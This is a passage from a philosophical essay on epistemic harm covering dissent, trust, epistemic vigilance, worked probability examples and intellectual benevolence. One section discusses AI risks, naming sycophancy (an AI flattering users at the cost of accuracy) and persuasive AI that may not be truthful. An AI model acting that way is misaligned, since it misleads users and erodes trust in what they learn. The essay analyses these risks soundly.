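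Pollution fits Fleisher and Šešelja's definition well. It harms people who end up with false beliefs, and it also harms those who happen to be right, because the signs they depend on have become less reliable. This holds even if Levy overestimates how rational people are, since people who think lazily are also worse off when the signs are less reliable.

Levy recommends managing the environment in which people form beliefs, for instance by making it harder to appear expert without earning it. He recognises that this may look like manipulation. The ulcer case suggests another danger, since the recognised experts were wrong about the cause for decades. In 1970, most doctors would have thought that someone who correctly insisted on bacteria was contradicting the authorities, and efforts like those Levy recommends might have silenced that person.

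### When dissent does damage

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, agree with most philosophers of science that dissent usually helps inquiry, but argue that some dissent holds knowledge back. Such dissent can force scientists to keep answering unhelpful objections. It can also make them afraid to study certain topics, or to defend their conclusions as firmly as they think the evidence warrants.

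Their main example is the "hockey stick" graph, which Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998. It shows a steep recent rise in northern hemisphere temperatures. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, claimed in 2003 that the graph rested on bad data, but they had used an incorrect version of the data set. In 2005 they claimed that the graph's shape came from a statistical choice, but their own analysis had discarded as noise a pattern that represented global warming.

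Climate scientists quickly dismissed both objections, but an article in the *Wall Street Journal* presented McIntyre as a brave outsider. Joe Barton, who headed a committee of the US House of Representatives, then wrote to Mann demanding his funding sources, computer code and a detailed history of his research. Barton implied that he could compel an answer, though he had no power to do so. Mann later wrote that replying took a great deal of time and required legal advice, and that he would rather have spent the time on teaching and research. Climate science therefore lost the work he would have done in that time, though nobody can say exactly what it would have been.

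A test that separates this kind of dissent from the useful kind is harder to find. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, once offered $10,000 to scientists for results that contradicted a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Biddle and Leuschner point out that scientists often aim for a particular result, and that this helps them organise their work, so paying for only one answer does not by itself make the offer harmful. They add that a desire for money or fame can do good by spreading researchers over different approaches. Dissent from people who care only about money or politics probably is harmful, but some climate sceptics are sincere, and motives are hard to establish.

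Biddle and Leuschner look instead at how dissenters handle the risk of error. Their conditions for harmful dissent include breaking accepted research standards, severe consequences if the hypothesis is wrongly rejected, and a readiness to protect producers from the consequences of a mistake by putting the public at risk. *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a later critique, argues that neither a non-epistemic agenda nor severe consequences are necessary or sufficient for dissent to be harmful. On this view, the harm depends on whether someone produces skewed science and spreads it effectively.

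The critique fits better with a definition of harm as loss of knowledge. The damage a warmer climate would do explains why people fund the dissent and why it matters so much, but it doesn't determine whether the dissent leaves scientists knowing less. Still, an account based on spreading skewed science could miss the harm caused by fear. A scientist who avoids a topic after seeing what happened to Mann has lost a line of inquiry without believing anything false. The damage may also last, since *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* argues that such criticism can create conditions in which people develop bad intellectual habits.

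### Three ways AI could cause epistemic harm

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, name three main ways AI could damage what people collectively know: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. The paper is concerned with how well people can collectively reason and reach true beliefs, and with the state of the information they share. On Fleisher and Šešelja's definition, each mechanism causes harm only when it leaves someone, or a system people rely on, worse off.

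Persuasion causes epistemic harm whenever it produces a false belief. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate, is an example if it reinforces a user's mistake. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people, and that it may not be reliably truthful because of difficulties in training. Such a system would harm even the users it convinced of something true, because it could have convinced them of the opposite just as easily. But Yang and colleagues also list incitement to crime and the escalation of conflict under persuasion. These are not epistemic harms in themselves, since a chatbot could encourage someone to commit a burglary without misleading them about anything.

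Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments by Valerio Capraro and colleagues, who asked people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. People working alone answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2 per cent for those with access to an AI model. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent.

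The people with AI were clearly worse off than the group without it, a comparison that the ulcer case lacks. However, the researchers deliberately chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong. With questions it usually got right, the same deference would have made people more accurate. The experiments therefore show that AI can cause epistemic harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

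A gradual loss of skill is harder to establish. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Gerlich in which people who often used AI tools did worse on critical thinking. This is an association, and people who already find such thinking difficult may use AI more. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) sketches how a loss might develop. A user first feels rational for having consulted a system, then becomes less confident in their own judgement, and eventually follows the system's guidance out of habit.

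*AI as Part of Self* (2026) notes that earlier tools often led people to reorganise and specialise their mental work without any decline, but argues that AI is different because it also explains and evaluates. Whether losing a skill is a harm depends partly on one's theory of value. For a veritist, who holds that only true belief matters, someone with a reliable tool may be no worse off without the skill. But a person who can no longer assess the tool's answers also can't tell when it has stopped being reliable, so even a veritist has some reason to worry.

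When AI systems and people learn from each other's output, the resulting feedback loop can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) summarises research in which AI made individuals more productive while their ideas became less diverse. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that similar output is not bad in itself, since training a model to be more accurate also narrows the range of what it is likely to write. The similarity becomes a problem when people stop encountering other points of view. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that this loss would matter even if every statement were accurate, because people would have fewer perspectives from which to criticise accepted views.

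A veritist who only counted true beliefs would find no harm in a narrow set of accurate statements. One who also considered reliability might, since a community with fewer perspectives is less likely to notice its mistakes. The acid theory shows how this can happen without AI. Each researcher may have had a good reason to study acid, but together they left nobody studying bacteria. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) makes a similar point with a mathematical model in which the decline comes from the interaction between people and AI systems rather than from a fault in either. The model shows how a decline could happen but isn't evidence that one is under way.

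Feedback loops come closest of the three mechanisms to a collective epistemic harm, since one user who avoids AI does almost nothing to keep ideas varied. They also show why Politi's criticism matters. Millions of users cannot realistically mobilise one another, and most cannot see that the range of ideas is shrinking. If anyone has a duty to act first, it is probably the developers and researchers who can measure the change.

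### A true result that stops a field

Critics object that a definition this wide covers too much, including some true reports. Suppose a careful pathologist in 1950 examines samples from ulcer patients with the best stains available, sees no bacteria, and publishes exactly that, without claiming that bacteria are absent. The result discourages other researchers, who turn to studying acid instead, and this delays the discovery of the bacterium by twenty years.

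Readers of the report are better off on the day it is published, because they have learned something true. Twenty years later, the field knows less than it would have if the pathologist had said nothing. The definition does not specify when to make the comparison, so the same report can count as a benefit or a harm depending on the date chosen. A veritist cannot settle the matter by counting beliefs either, because one truth about ulcers may matter more than a hundred about stains.

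If we judge by the longer period, publishing the report harmed the field. That sounds wrong mostly because the word "harm" suggests that someone is to blame. The pathologist breached no duty, and keeping the result secret would have deprived colleagues of evidence they were entitled to, as the drug company's secrecy did. The mistake was to treat a failure to see bacteria as a reason to stop looking. Colleagues who understood the limits of the stains should have pointed them out and tried to get someone to continue the work.

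Suppose that bacteria had nothing to do with ulcers. Giving up the search would have saved years of effort, and a veritist would see no loss. Fleisher and Šešelja say that the duty they propose still applies, because abandoning a theory that is worth pursuing risks epistemic harm even if the theory is false. They are right about the duty, since nobody in 1950 could have known whether bacteria played a role. If justification also has value, there may be a loss as well, because the researchers would have been right about bacteria but would have given up before they had good enough reason to be sure.

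## Epistemic harm as the loss of trust among inquirers

The pathologist's report delayed research on ulcers because colleagues believed it and read too much into it. Suppose instead that they distrust it because stories of invented results have spread through the field. Every laboratory that wants to know what the stains show now has to collect and examine its own samples. The published reports are all true, and nobody has formed a false belief about ulcers. But a dozen laboratories are repeating work that one person has already done, and they have less time for new questions.

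On this view, inquiry depends on trust, so losing trust damages inquiry before anyone believes anything false. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, gives a practical reason much like Hardwig's. A scientist who did nothing but check colleagues' work could check only a tiny fraction of what they rely on. Some scientific models have changed so much over the years that no single person can verify them.

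Fleisher and Šešelja's definition covers this damage because people depend on the system of published reports, which now serves them worse. Exactly what they have lost depends on what trust is, which philosophers disagree about.

### What trust adds to reliance

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), compares trust to air, which people notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted. She distinguishes trust from mere reliance with the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed but not betrayed them. For Baier, to trust people is to rely on their goodwill, accepting that they could do harm and expecting that they won't.

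Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop still have to eat, and they may now rely on a security guard to frighten poisoners off. As Baier writes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." But fear is a poor substitute for goodwill, because it works only on conduct that somebody is watching. People who trust others also leave them some discretion in looking after what matters. A laboratory technician who fears an audit will keep the records that auditors read, but it takes goodwill to mention that two sample labels look switched when nobody would have blamed the technician for missing it. On Baier's account, a laboratory without trust loses this kind of unrequested help.

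On Karen Jones's related view, trust is a feeling of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this optimism restricts the inferences people draw about one another. A trusting co-author who finds an odd number in a colleague's table assumes a typing error and asks about it. A co-author without that optimism suspects fraud, and the same question sounds like an accusation. Jones also thinks that trustworthy people are moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. If colleagues stop counting on one another, they lose a reason to be careful.

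According to Richard Holton, to trust someone is to rely on them and be ready to feel betrayed if they let you down. This readiness is part of a wider attitude in which we hold people responsible for what they do. Machery's laboratory head can keep using the dishonest colleague's measurements after checking them, but would not be surprised by a second offence and would treat the colleague much like a faulty thermometer. The laboratory may lose little data this way, but it loses the chance to repair a failure through complaint and apology, because the head no longer expects an apology from the colleague.

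Holton thinks people can decide to trust, as when someone falls backwards to find out whether a group will catch them. If that is right, members of a research group damaged by fraud could decide to trust each other again. Levy replies that trust requires believing that the other person will do as expected, and that people cannot believe things at will, so they can only decide to rely on each other and hope that trust follows. Levy's view seems more plausible for research, because a scientist who suspects that a data set is invented can't decide to believe that it is real.

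Goodwill may not be necessary for trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill, and Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, reports that most theorists have since given up Baier's emphasis on goodwill. Katherine Hawley instead defines trust in terms of commitment, a definition that *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* examines. To trust someone to do something, in her sense, is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. We neither trust nor distrust a shelf, because it has no commitments.

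Kindness without a commitment is not enough for trust either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Hawley's example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch. Other people may come to rely on the leftovers, and the colleague may be fond of these people, but the colleague does not betray them if one day there are no leftovers.

Hawley's account of trust suits research well. Authors who publish measurements commit themselves to having made them, whatever they feel about their readers. If readers lose trust, they may think authors are still obliged to tell the truth but often fail to. Or publishing may stop counting as a commitment, and readers will treat a paper like an advertisement. They wouldn't feel cheated by a false claim, but they couldn't learn much from the paper even if it was accurate.

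Nguyen describes a form of trust that requires no view about anyone's motives and can extend to objects. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept that the thing will work and to set aside doubts about it, though strong enough evidence can still make them question it. For example, an experienced climber concentrates on the climb without thinking about the rope, while a beginner may worry about the rope despite knowing that modern ropes don't break in normal use.

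Nguyen was once in a head-on collision, after another driver lost control and crossed a narrow country road. Afterwards Nguyen still believed the average driver had as much goodwill as before, and relied on other drivers just as much, but could no longer stop thinking about them. A researcher who loses trust in this way, and keeps wondering whether a data set is genuine, has less time and attention for what the data mean.

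Nguyen presents this as one form of trust alongside the others, so a research group could suffer all these losses at once, and they may need different repairs. If authors no longer know what they are committing themselves to, a journal can spell it out. That won't help a reader who accepts every commitment and still can't stop worrying. Nervous climbers stop worrying by taking small falls until falling bores them, and a nervous reader may need a long run of reports that turn out to be sound.

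### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that an unquestioning attitude need not be reckless, even when some speakers lie, because people check what others tell them nearly all the time, mostly without noticing. They call these checks epistemic vigilance and regard them as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself.

They compare conversation to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also track where everyone is going and watch more closely when somebody walks erratically. Each can trust the others partly because they are all watching. Conversation needs similar checks because speakers and hearers have different interests. A hearer wants to learn something true, while a speaker wants to produce an effect, which a falsehood sometimes does better. If hearers never checked, lying would benefit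 speakers so often that listening might no longer be worthwhile.

Some checks assess whether the speaker is competent and benevolent. Benevolence here means only that the speaker intends to share what they know. Some philosophers count a more demanding trait, concern for other people's learning, as a virtue. A person can pass these checks on one occasion and fail them on another. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is a good source on Japanese prints except when she is selling one.

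Other checks concern what the speaker says. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Becoming a doctor takes too long for both to be true, so you have to give up your belief about Gil or doubt Lucy. Sperber and colleagues think that people notice such conflicts with little effort, because understanding a remark already brings the relevant beliefs to mind.

An experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seemed to show that people have no such protection. Participants read statements about invented Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, as though they had believed them at first. But participants could infer nothing further from learning that a monishna is not a star. In later experiments with statements whose falsity would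 matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", people did not accept them automatically. Children are selective too. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been kind and accurate, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

There is much less evidence that vigilance catches liars. Sperber and colleagues concede that even trained people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds. Kourken Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), concludes that testimony is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest. On this view, hearers look out for deception but catch little of it, and deliberate checking works well but takes too much effort to do often. Sperber and colleagues could answer that speakers are honest partly because they expect hearers to check. That may be true, but research on lie detection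 still suggests that hearers would have little protection if many speakers stopped being honest.

### Two betrayals of trust

Levy tests these ideas on two cases from academic life. In 2017 and 2018, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian sent 20 hoax papers to journals in fields such as gender studies, to show that such journals would publish nonsense if it suited their politics. The hoaxers had to stop early when one journal and several reporters tried to confirm an author's identity. By then, journals had accepted seven papers and rejected six. Levy doubts that the result shows low standards. The hoaxers made 48 submissions, journals rejected their first attempts without review, and the hoaxers succeeded only after rewriting papers in response to reviewers' comments.

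The other case began in July 2020, when the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced on Twitter that an anonymous anthropology professor, known as @sciencing_bi, had died of COVID-19. The professor had told followers that Arizona State University made her teach in person, and many were furious with the university. The story was soon discredited, and McLaughlin admitted that she had invented the professor.

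Levy uses a distinction from an earlier paper by Fleisher to explain what the victims could have checked. Readers can judge an author's arguments for themselves, but they have to trust the author about claims made without argument, such as that the philosopher Mencius belonged to the Confucian tradition. Mathematicians can in principle check nearly everything in a mathematics paper. Historians who report what they found in an archive ask for much more trust, because few readers will ever go there.

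Accepting a bad argument is therefore a reviewer's mistake in a way that accepting invented data may not be. This distinction fits one analysis of the hoax, which found that less prestigious journals were more likely to accept the papers, except for those that reported data. Stricter reviewers can reject a weak argument, but they cannot see that data were invented. Levy adds that some of the hoax papers may have been real contributions, since an argument can be good even if its author is insincere.

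Followers who checked @sciencing_bi's claims against their own beliefs would not have exposed her either. They disagreed with some of her opinions, but they had no reason to find it strange that a professor had to teach during the pandemic. A liar who knows the audience can choose a story that fits its beliefs, and the hoaxers had reviewers to tell them what didn't fit. So checking content is most useful against honest mistakes and careless lies.

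The geneticist Michael Eisen, who had helped to spread @sciencing_bi's posts, said afterwards that "we should have known". @sciencing_bi had used stock photographs, collected donations through McLaughlin's account, and sometimes answered questions addressed to McLaughlin. Levy replies that an untenured professor in hiding might do all this, especially since McLaughlin claimed to be her partner.

Levy slightly overstates the case in suggesting that these signs were about as likely if the story was true as if it was false, but the conclusion is still reasonable. Suppose one account in 100 is fake, and three independent signs are each twice as likely on a fake account as on a real one. Together, the three signs raise the probability that the account is fake from 1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. That might justify a discreet question, but the person is still very probably real.

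### The cost of checking harder

Levy concludes that academics should go on trusting by default, and that trying to be slightly more suspicious would probably backfire. The checks people make automatically leave trust intact, but deliberate checks tend to destroy it. Someone who installs cameras to watch a friend look after the children no longer trusts the friend. Even reviewing the friend's past behaviour is risky, because most behaviour is ambiguous. Shyness can look like evasion and confidence like an act, so someone who starts looking for signs of deceit will find them and then look harder.

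Levy also expects stricter standards to exclude more honest speakers than liars, because honest speakers are much more common. Suppose 10 accounts in 1,000 are fake, and a test catches 90 per cent of the fakes but also flags 10 per cent of the genuine accounts. Removing every flagged account would exclude 9 fake accounts and 99 genuine ones.

Those 99 would probably not be a random selection. Levy expects people with less polish and fewer connections to raise more suspicion, while a practised deceiver seems polished. This is particularly important when impostors pose as members of disadvantaged groups, as McLaughlin did by giving @sciencing_bi Hopi ancestry. Such impostors benefit from the credit listeners give to first-hand experience and from some listeners' efforts to make up for prejudice. If listeners respond with suspicion, real members of the group will suffer more of the testimonial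 injustice that Fricker describes.

Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, challenges the idea that monitoring always undermines trust, partly by distinguishing monitoring that people know about from monitoring they don't. The distinction weakens Levy's camera example. A journal that asks every author for their data isn't accusing anyone, and a researcher can comply without feeling under suspicion. Frost-Arnold's warning that scientists may resent monitoring still applies to heavy checks or checks on selected people.

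Levy's cases also show that somebody has to check deliberately. The hoax ended because a journal and reporters tried to find out who an author was, and McLaughlin confessed under pressure from people who had begun asking questions. Levy can accept this, since Levy's view allows people to question a speaker once they notice signs of deception, and academic networks already contain many ways of detecting it. But then most people can safely trust by default only because a few are more suspicious. If those few gave up, everyone else would have nothing from which to learn what to check for automatically, because people rarely notice the deceptions that succeed.

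### Well-placed trust

More trust is not always better. O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting people who are trustworthy and not trusting those who aren't. Losing trust in people who didn't deserve it does no harm. Baier similarly notes that conspiracy and exploitation also thrive on trust, and that breaking up such trust can be right.

Losing trust in people who deserve it damages inquiry, as does losing the signs by which others could recognise them. O'Neill's objection defeats the simple view that any loss of trust among inquirers is damage. Patients, for example, gained when they stopped trusting companies that hid bad trials.

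O'Neill recognises that well-placed trust is hard to achieve. Levy quotes her remark that the evidence people find typically "under-determines judgments of trustworthiness", meaning that it fits more than one verdict. @sciencing_bi's followers may have had good reasons to trust her, but their trust was still badly placed. One response is to make more speakers trustworthy, so that more trust is well placed even when hearers judge no better than before.

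Another response is to aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the source's trustworthiness. This is good advice, but a simple calculation shows that a hearer who follows it perfectly can still end up much worse off.

### When guesses dilute honest reports

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a university is making its staff teach in person, and initially gives "yes" a probability of 50 per cent. Staff post independent reports. They are honest but sometimes misunderstand the policy, so their reports are right 90 per cent of the time. Each report is nine times as likely to be right as wrong, so it multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by nine. Two reports that agree raise the odds from 1:1 to 81:1, a probability of 98.8 per cent.

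If half of the reports are replaced with guesses that look exactly like the honest ones but are right only half the time, a report drawn from the mixed pool is right 70 per cent of the time, the average of 90 and 50. The guesses could come from bored strangers or a language model. Each report now multiplies the odds by only 7/3, so two that agree give odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 84.5 per cent.

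| Reports, all agreeing | Confidence when all are honest | Confidence when half are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 92.7% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 96.7% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 98.6% |

A reader who wants to be more than 98 per cent sure used to need two agreeing reports from the honest pool and now needs five from the mixed one. In practice the difference is larger, because reports in the mixed pool also contradict one another more often, and a "yes" and a "no" cancel out. The reader has to keep collecting until one answer leads by two in the honest pool or by five in the mixed one, which takes about 2.4 and 12 reports on average, respectively.

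This reader's trust in the pool is perfectly calibrated, and they may believe nothing false, yet inquiry now takes about five times as much work. Many people would give up before the twelfth report and never find out the answer.

The honest staff have lost credibility too. They are as accurate as ever, but a report that used to raise a reader's confidence to 90 per cent now raises it only to 70. Unlike Matilda, who lost her credibility by lying, they lost theirs because of what others did. The reader isn't prejudiced and has not wronged them, so Fricker would not call this testimonial injustice. If anyone has wronged them, it is whoever added the guesses. The reader's trust is also not well placed in O'Neill's sense, because 70 per cent is too low for every honest report and too high for every guess.

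A reader who doesn't notice the change, and still trusts each report at 90 per cent, is harmed differently, by making more mistakes than they expect. Across 1,000 such questions with two reports on each, the reports in the honest pool agree on 820, and are right on 810 and wrong on 10. In the mixed pool they agree on only 580, and are right on 490 and wrong on 90. When two reports agree, the trusting reader is 98.8 per cent sure of the answer, and so expects about 7 mistakes among the 580 but makes 90. Experiments can show whether readers lower their trust when AI-written text joins a pool, but in this example they are worse off whether they do or not.

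The calculation assumes that the reports are independent. McLaughlin and @sciencing_bi appeared to be two witnesses but were the same person. When one person runs two accounts, their agreement adds no evidence, and a reader who counts them as separate witnesses will be overconfident even if that person is usually right.

Readers can recover some of the loss if they can tell honest reports from guesses, even imperfectly. If they apply the test that removed 9 fakes and 99 real people to 1,000 reports, half of them guesses, 450 honest reports and 50 guesses remain. These are right 86 per cent of the time, and when two of them agree, they are now right 97.4 per cent of the time. The test is therefore well worth using when fakes are common, even though it did mostly damage when they were rare. Levy allows for this by defending default trust only until fraud becomes so widespread that the harms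 outweigh the benefits.

Honest speakers can also try to set themselves apart. Michaelian discusses a principle from biology that some animal signals, such as a peacock's tail, are reliable because they are hard to fake. Words are easy to fake, so an honest member of staff would have to add something a guesser can't easily copy, such as a real name or a staff card. This would help the reader, but an untenured professor who fears losing their job may not be able to take that risk, and such people often know what the university would rather keep quiet.

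## Benevolence in inquiry: caring whether others come to know

On the view this section considers, inquiry needs people who care whether others learn things, and a community knows less when they stop caring. The reader who wanted to know about the university's teaching policy depended on staff who posted about it without being paid, some of whom risked annoying their employer. If they had all kept quiet, the reader would have had no reports to trust or distrust. Similarly, a laboratory technician who notices that two sample labels look switched could say nothing, and would probably save some work by doing so.

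### The motive and its skills

The philosopher T. Ryan Byerly calls this motive intellectual benevolence. Open for Debate's *Being an Intellectually Dependable Person* (2020) describes it as caring for its own sake about how well other people's inquiries go. Someone who has it wants others to gain true beliefs, knowledge and understanding, and to become better at inquiry. This is more demanding than the benevolence people check for in ordinary epistemic vigilance, which is only an intention to share what one knows and can be found even in a tour guide who cares only about the fee.

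Byerly and Haggard (2022), in *Expansive Other-Regarding Virtues and Civic Excellence*, list four other virtues that put this motive into practice. The pathologist who looked for bacteria in ulcer samples in 1950 could have used all of them:

- *Intellectual transparency* is a tendency to share one's perspective faithfully. The pathologist would have mentioned any private doubts about whether the stains could show the bacteria at all.
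- *Communicative clarity* is a tendency to remove ambiguities. The report would have distinguished "I saw no bacteria" from "there are no bacteria".
- *Audience sensitivity* means adjusting what one says to the people who will hear it. Many readers were doctors who had never stained a sample and would not have known what the method could miss.
- *Epistemic guidance* means helping others with the risks of inquiry, for instance by warning them not to give up before somebody had tried a better stain.

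A few more sentences of this kind might have kept the search going.

In *The Values of Intellectual Transparency*, Byerly (2023) describes transparency as sharing one's perspective, which includes experiences, arguments and standards of evidence as well as beliefs. To do this, people need to know their own minds, which isn't always easy, and have the words to describe them. They need to distinguish, for example, believing that a claim is false from merely not believing that it is true. Transparent people still have no reason to speak when others already have the information or plainly won't listen.

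These five virtues don't require expertise, so a junior technician can have all of them. A leading expert who lacks them may pass on very little.

Byerly's account has a forerunner in Kawall's *Other–Regarding Epistemic Virtues* (2002). Kawall argues that living in a community gives people goals besides the one epistemologists often assume, which is to get as much knowledge as possible for themselves. On this view, traits such as honesty, patience, creativity and a refusal to misuse one's standing as an expert are epistemic virtues because they tend to produce knowledge for the community. Kawall judges traits by their results, while Byerly looks at motives, so a vain lecturer who explains things well for applause might pass Kawall's test but would fail Byerly's.

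Jarczewski and Riggs (2025), in *Socializing Virtue Epistemology*, point out a difficulty with counting benevolence as an intellectual virtue. Standard theories value an intellectual virtue for what it does for the person who has it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, for example, treats knowledge as primarily good for the person who has it. On that view, caring about other people's knowledge looks like a moral virtue, much like generosity.

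Jarczewski and Riggs, developing an idea from Kawall, argue that human beings mostly succeed at inquiry together, so being a clear and honest informant is part of being a good inquirer, just as being open-minded is. This is a better reason to count benevolence as an epistemic virtue than the benefit to oneself. People learn most of what they know from others, so anyone who helps colleagues also improves their own sources, but this does not cover a scientist who spends the last week before retirement labelling old data. Whether we call a lack of benevolence a moral or an epistemic failing makes little difference to the question of harm. If the retiring scientist doesn't label the data, whoever inherits them will know less.

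### Help that contracts cannot fully replace

Sharing data well mostly benefits other people. Suppose a scientist publishes a data set whose columns have names like "v7b". Explaining the columns would take the scientist six hours, while each of 20 other laboratories would need ten hours to work them out. The explanation would save those laboratories 200 hours but would save the scientist no time. A scientist who wants others to be able to use the data will write it anyway.

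Answering beginners' questions is similar. A doctoral student can lose a week to a problem that an experienced colleague could solve in ten minutes, and the colleague gains almost nothing by helping, especially if the student works elsewhere.

A reviewer's effort is harder to see from outside. One reviewer spends two days redoing a calculation, while another assumes it is correct. If it is correct, both recommend publication, and the editor may never find out which of them checked.

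Reading an opponent charitably also takes effort, because it means looking for the strongest version of an argument before answering it. A supporter of the acid theory of ulcers could have dismissed the bacterial theory because nobody could reliably identify the bacteria. A charitable reader would have asked what evidence could settle the matter, which would have helped everyone following the debate. Jarczewski and Riggs report that Kawall thinks people have duties to develop the skills of a good listener as well as those of a good teacher.

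Contracts and rewards can replace some of this. A funder can make public data a condition of a grant, and a university can pay people to teach. These measures work even on people who don't care whether anyone learns, but they work best when the result is easy to check. A funder can easily confirm that a data file exists, but someone has to try using the file to find out whether a stranger could. A scientist who cares only about the grant has a reason to upload the file and skip the explanation. Nobody can list in advance everything worth telling, either, so no job description would have required the technician to mention those two labels.

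Employees hide what they know from one another even though companies have contracts with all of them. Open for Debate repeats an estimate that this costs Fortune 500 companies more than $31 billion a year. The estimate comes from a 2004 article in a personnel magazine and concerns businesses, so it is weak evidence of the cost in research. It does suggest that paying people is not enough to make them share what they know.

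Some evidence suggests that people who care more about whether others come to know things also share more. Byerly and Haggard developed questionnaires for the five virtues and gave them to 509 people online. Those with higher scores also reported withholding knowledge less often and showed less of a tendency to manipulate others. However, participants were describing themselves, and a person who likes to appear helpful will do well on both sets of questions. The hidden profile task, which Byerly and Haggard recommend as an exercise for learners, would be a better test because researchers can watch what people do. Each member of a group holds some facts that the others lack, and the group is likely to miss the best answer unless members share them.

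### Malevolence and indifference

*Epistemic Malevolence* (Baehr, 2010) describes the most direct opposite of intellectual benevolence. Malevolence is opposition to the good as such. A malevolent person makes an enemy of something good, acts against it and can't easily give up the hostility. Epistemic malevolence is the same attitude towards knowledge or the ability to reason. Its impersonal form is opposition to knowledge itself, and its personal form is opposition to another person's share of knowledge.

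Philosophical sceptics, who deny that anyone can know anything, are not malevolent on this account, since they may wish they were wrong. Baehr's example of impersonal malevolence is a "suspicionist", modelled loosely on the ideas of Michel Foucault, who thinks that people pursue knowledge in order to dominate others and urges friends and colleagues to stop pursuing it. She is malevolent only if she has really come to treat knowledge as an enemy, rather than just caring a great deal about social justice. If she had good reasons to think knowledge harmful, she would not be malevolent. She cannot oppose *all* knowledge, because her campaign depends on knowing how to persuade people.

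The personal kind is easier to recognise. In George Orwell's *1984*, O'Brien trains his prisoners to overlook logical errors and accept contradictions. Frederick Douglass's autobiography describes a real example. Sophia Auld, who held Douglass in slavery, began to teach him to read, but stopped after her husband told her that learning would make Douglass unmanageable. From then on, she would rush at Douglass in a fury and snatch away any newspaper she saw him with. Baehr is less certain about Descartes's imagined demon, which deceives people about everything. If it does so only for amusement, it may not be hostile enough to count.

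Baehr thinks people attack one another's knowledge less often than other goods. Someone who hates another person will usually attack things that matter more, such as life or health. Knowing something also doesn't leave less knowledge for others, so people have less reason to fight over it. Both points are plausible, although scientists compete for jobs and credit, which are scarce. Baehr also suggests that people acquire knowledge more independently than other goods, which makes it harder to take away. That fits badly with Hardwig's 99 physicists, any of whom could have ruined the result for the rest.

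*Epistemic Insouciance* (Cassam, 2018) describes a more casual failing, indifference to whether one's beliefs and statements have any basis in fact. Cassam's examples are politicians who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union in 2016, including Michael Gove, who told an interviewer that people had "had enough of experts". The main product of this attitude is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter pays no attention to it.

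Someone can care about the facts without caring whether other people know them. A chemist might check every measurement carefully and then leave the results in a drawer, not minding whether anyone else sees them. The chemist isn't insouciant in Cassam's sense, but lacks intellectual benevolence. The community loses the results, though the chemist has told it nothing false.

Cassam contrasts insouciance with the conduct of the tobacco industry. In the 1950s, after researchers discovered that smoking causes lung cancer, the industry hired a public relations firm, which recommended a committee to fund research that would cast doubt on the link. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote in a memo. The industry was not indifferent to the evidence, and many of its executives gave up smoking when they saw it.

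Cassam explains the damage using an account of knowledge in which people know something only if it is true, they are reasonably confident of it and they have a right to be. Suppose a smoker in 1960 knows that cigarettes cause cancer, but hears so many experts disagree that he loses this confidence. He no longer knows it, even though cigarettes are just as dangerous and the good evidence is just as strong as before.

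It is debatable whether this was malevolence in Baehr's sense. The companies opposed the spread of one fact, and they did it for money. Baehr allows malevolence to serve a further purpose, as when a soldier comes to hate the enemy out of love for his country, but he requires real enmity. Cassam does not require hostility and treats malevolence as a policy, which people can adopt or abandon. Cassam's broader sense is more helpful for comparing damage, because smokers lost the same knowledge whatever the executives felt about them.

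Frankfurt thought that bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lies are. We can test this with the pool of reports about the university's teaching policy. Honest reports were right 90 per cent of the time, and replacing half of them with guesses reduced the average to 70 per cent. People who say whatever comes to mind are like the guessers. Suppose instead that the newcomers are malevolent and know the policy as well as the staff do. When they try to mislead readers, they give the wrong answer 90 per cent of the time.

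| Share of honest reports replaced | Accuracy of the pool if by guesses | Accuracy of the pool if by lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| A quarter | 80% | 70% |
| Half | 70% | 50% |

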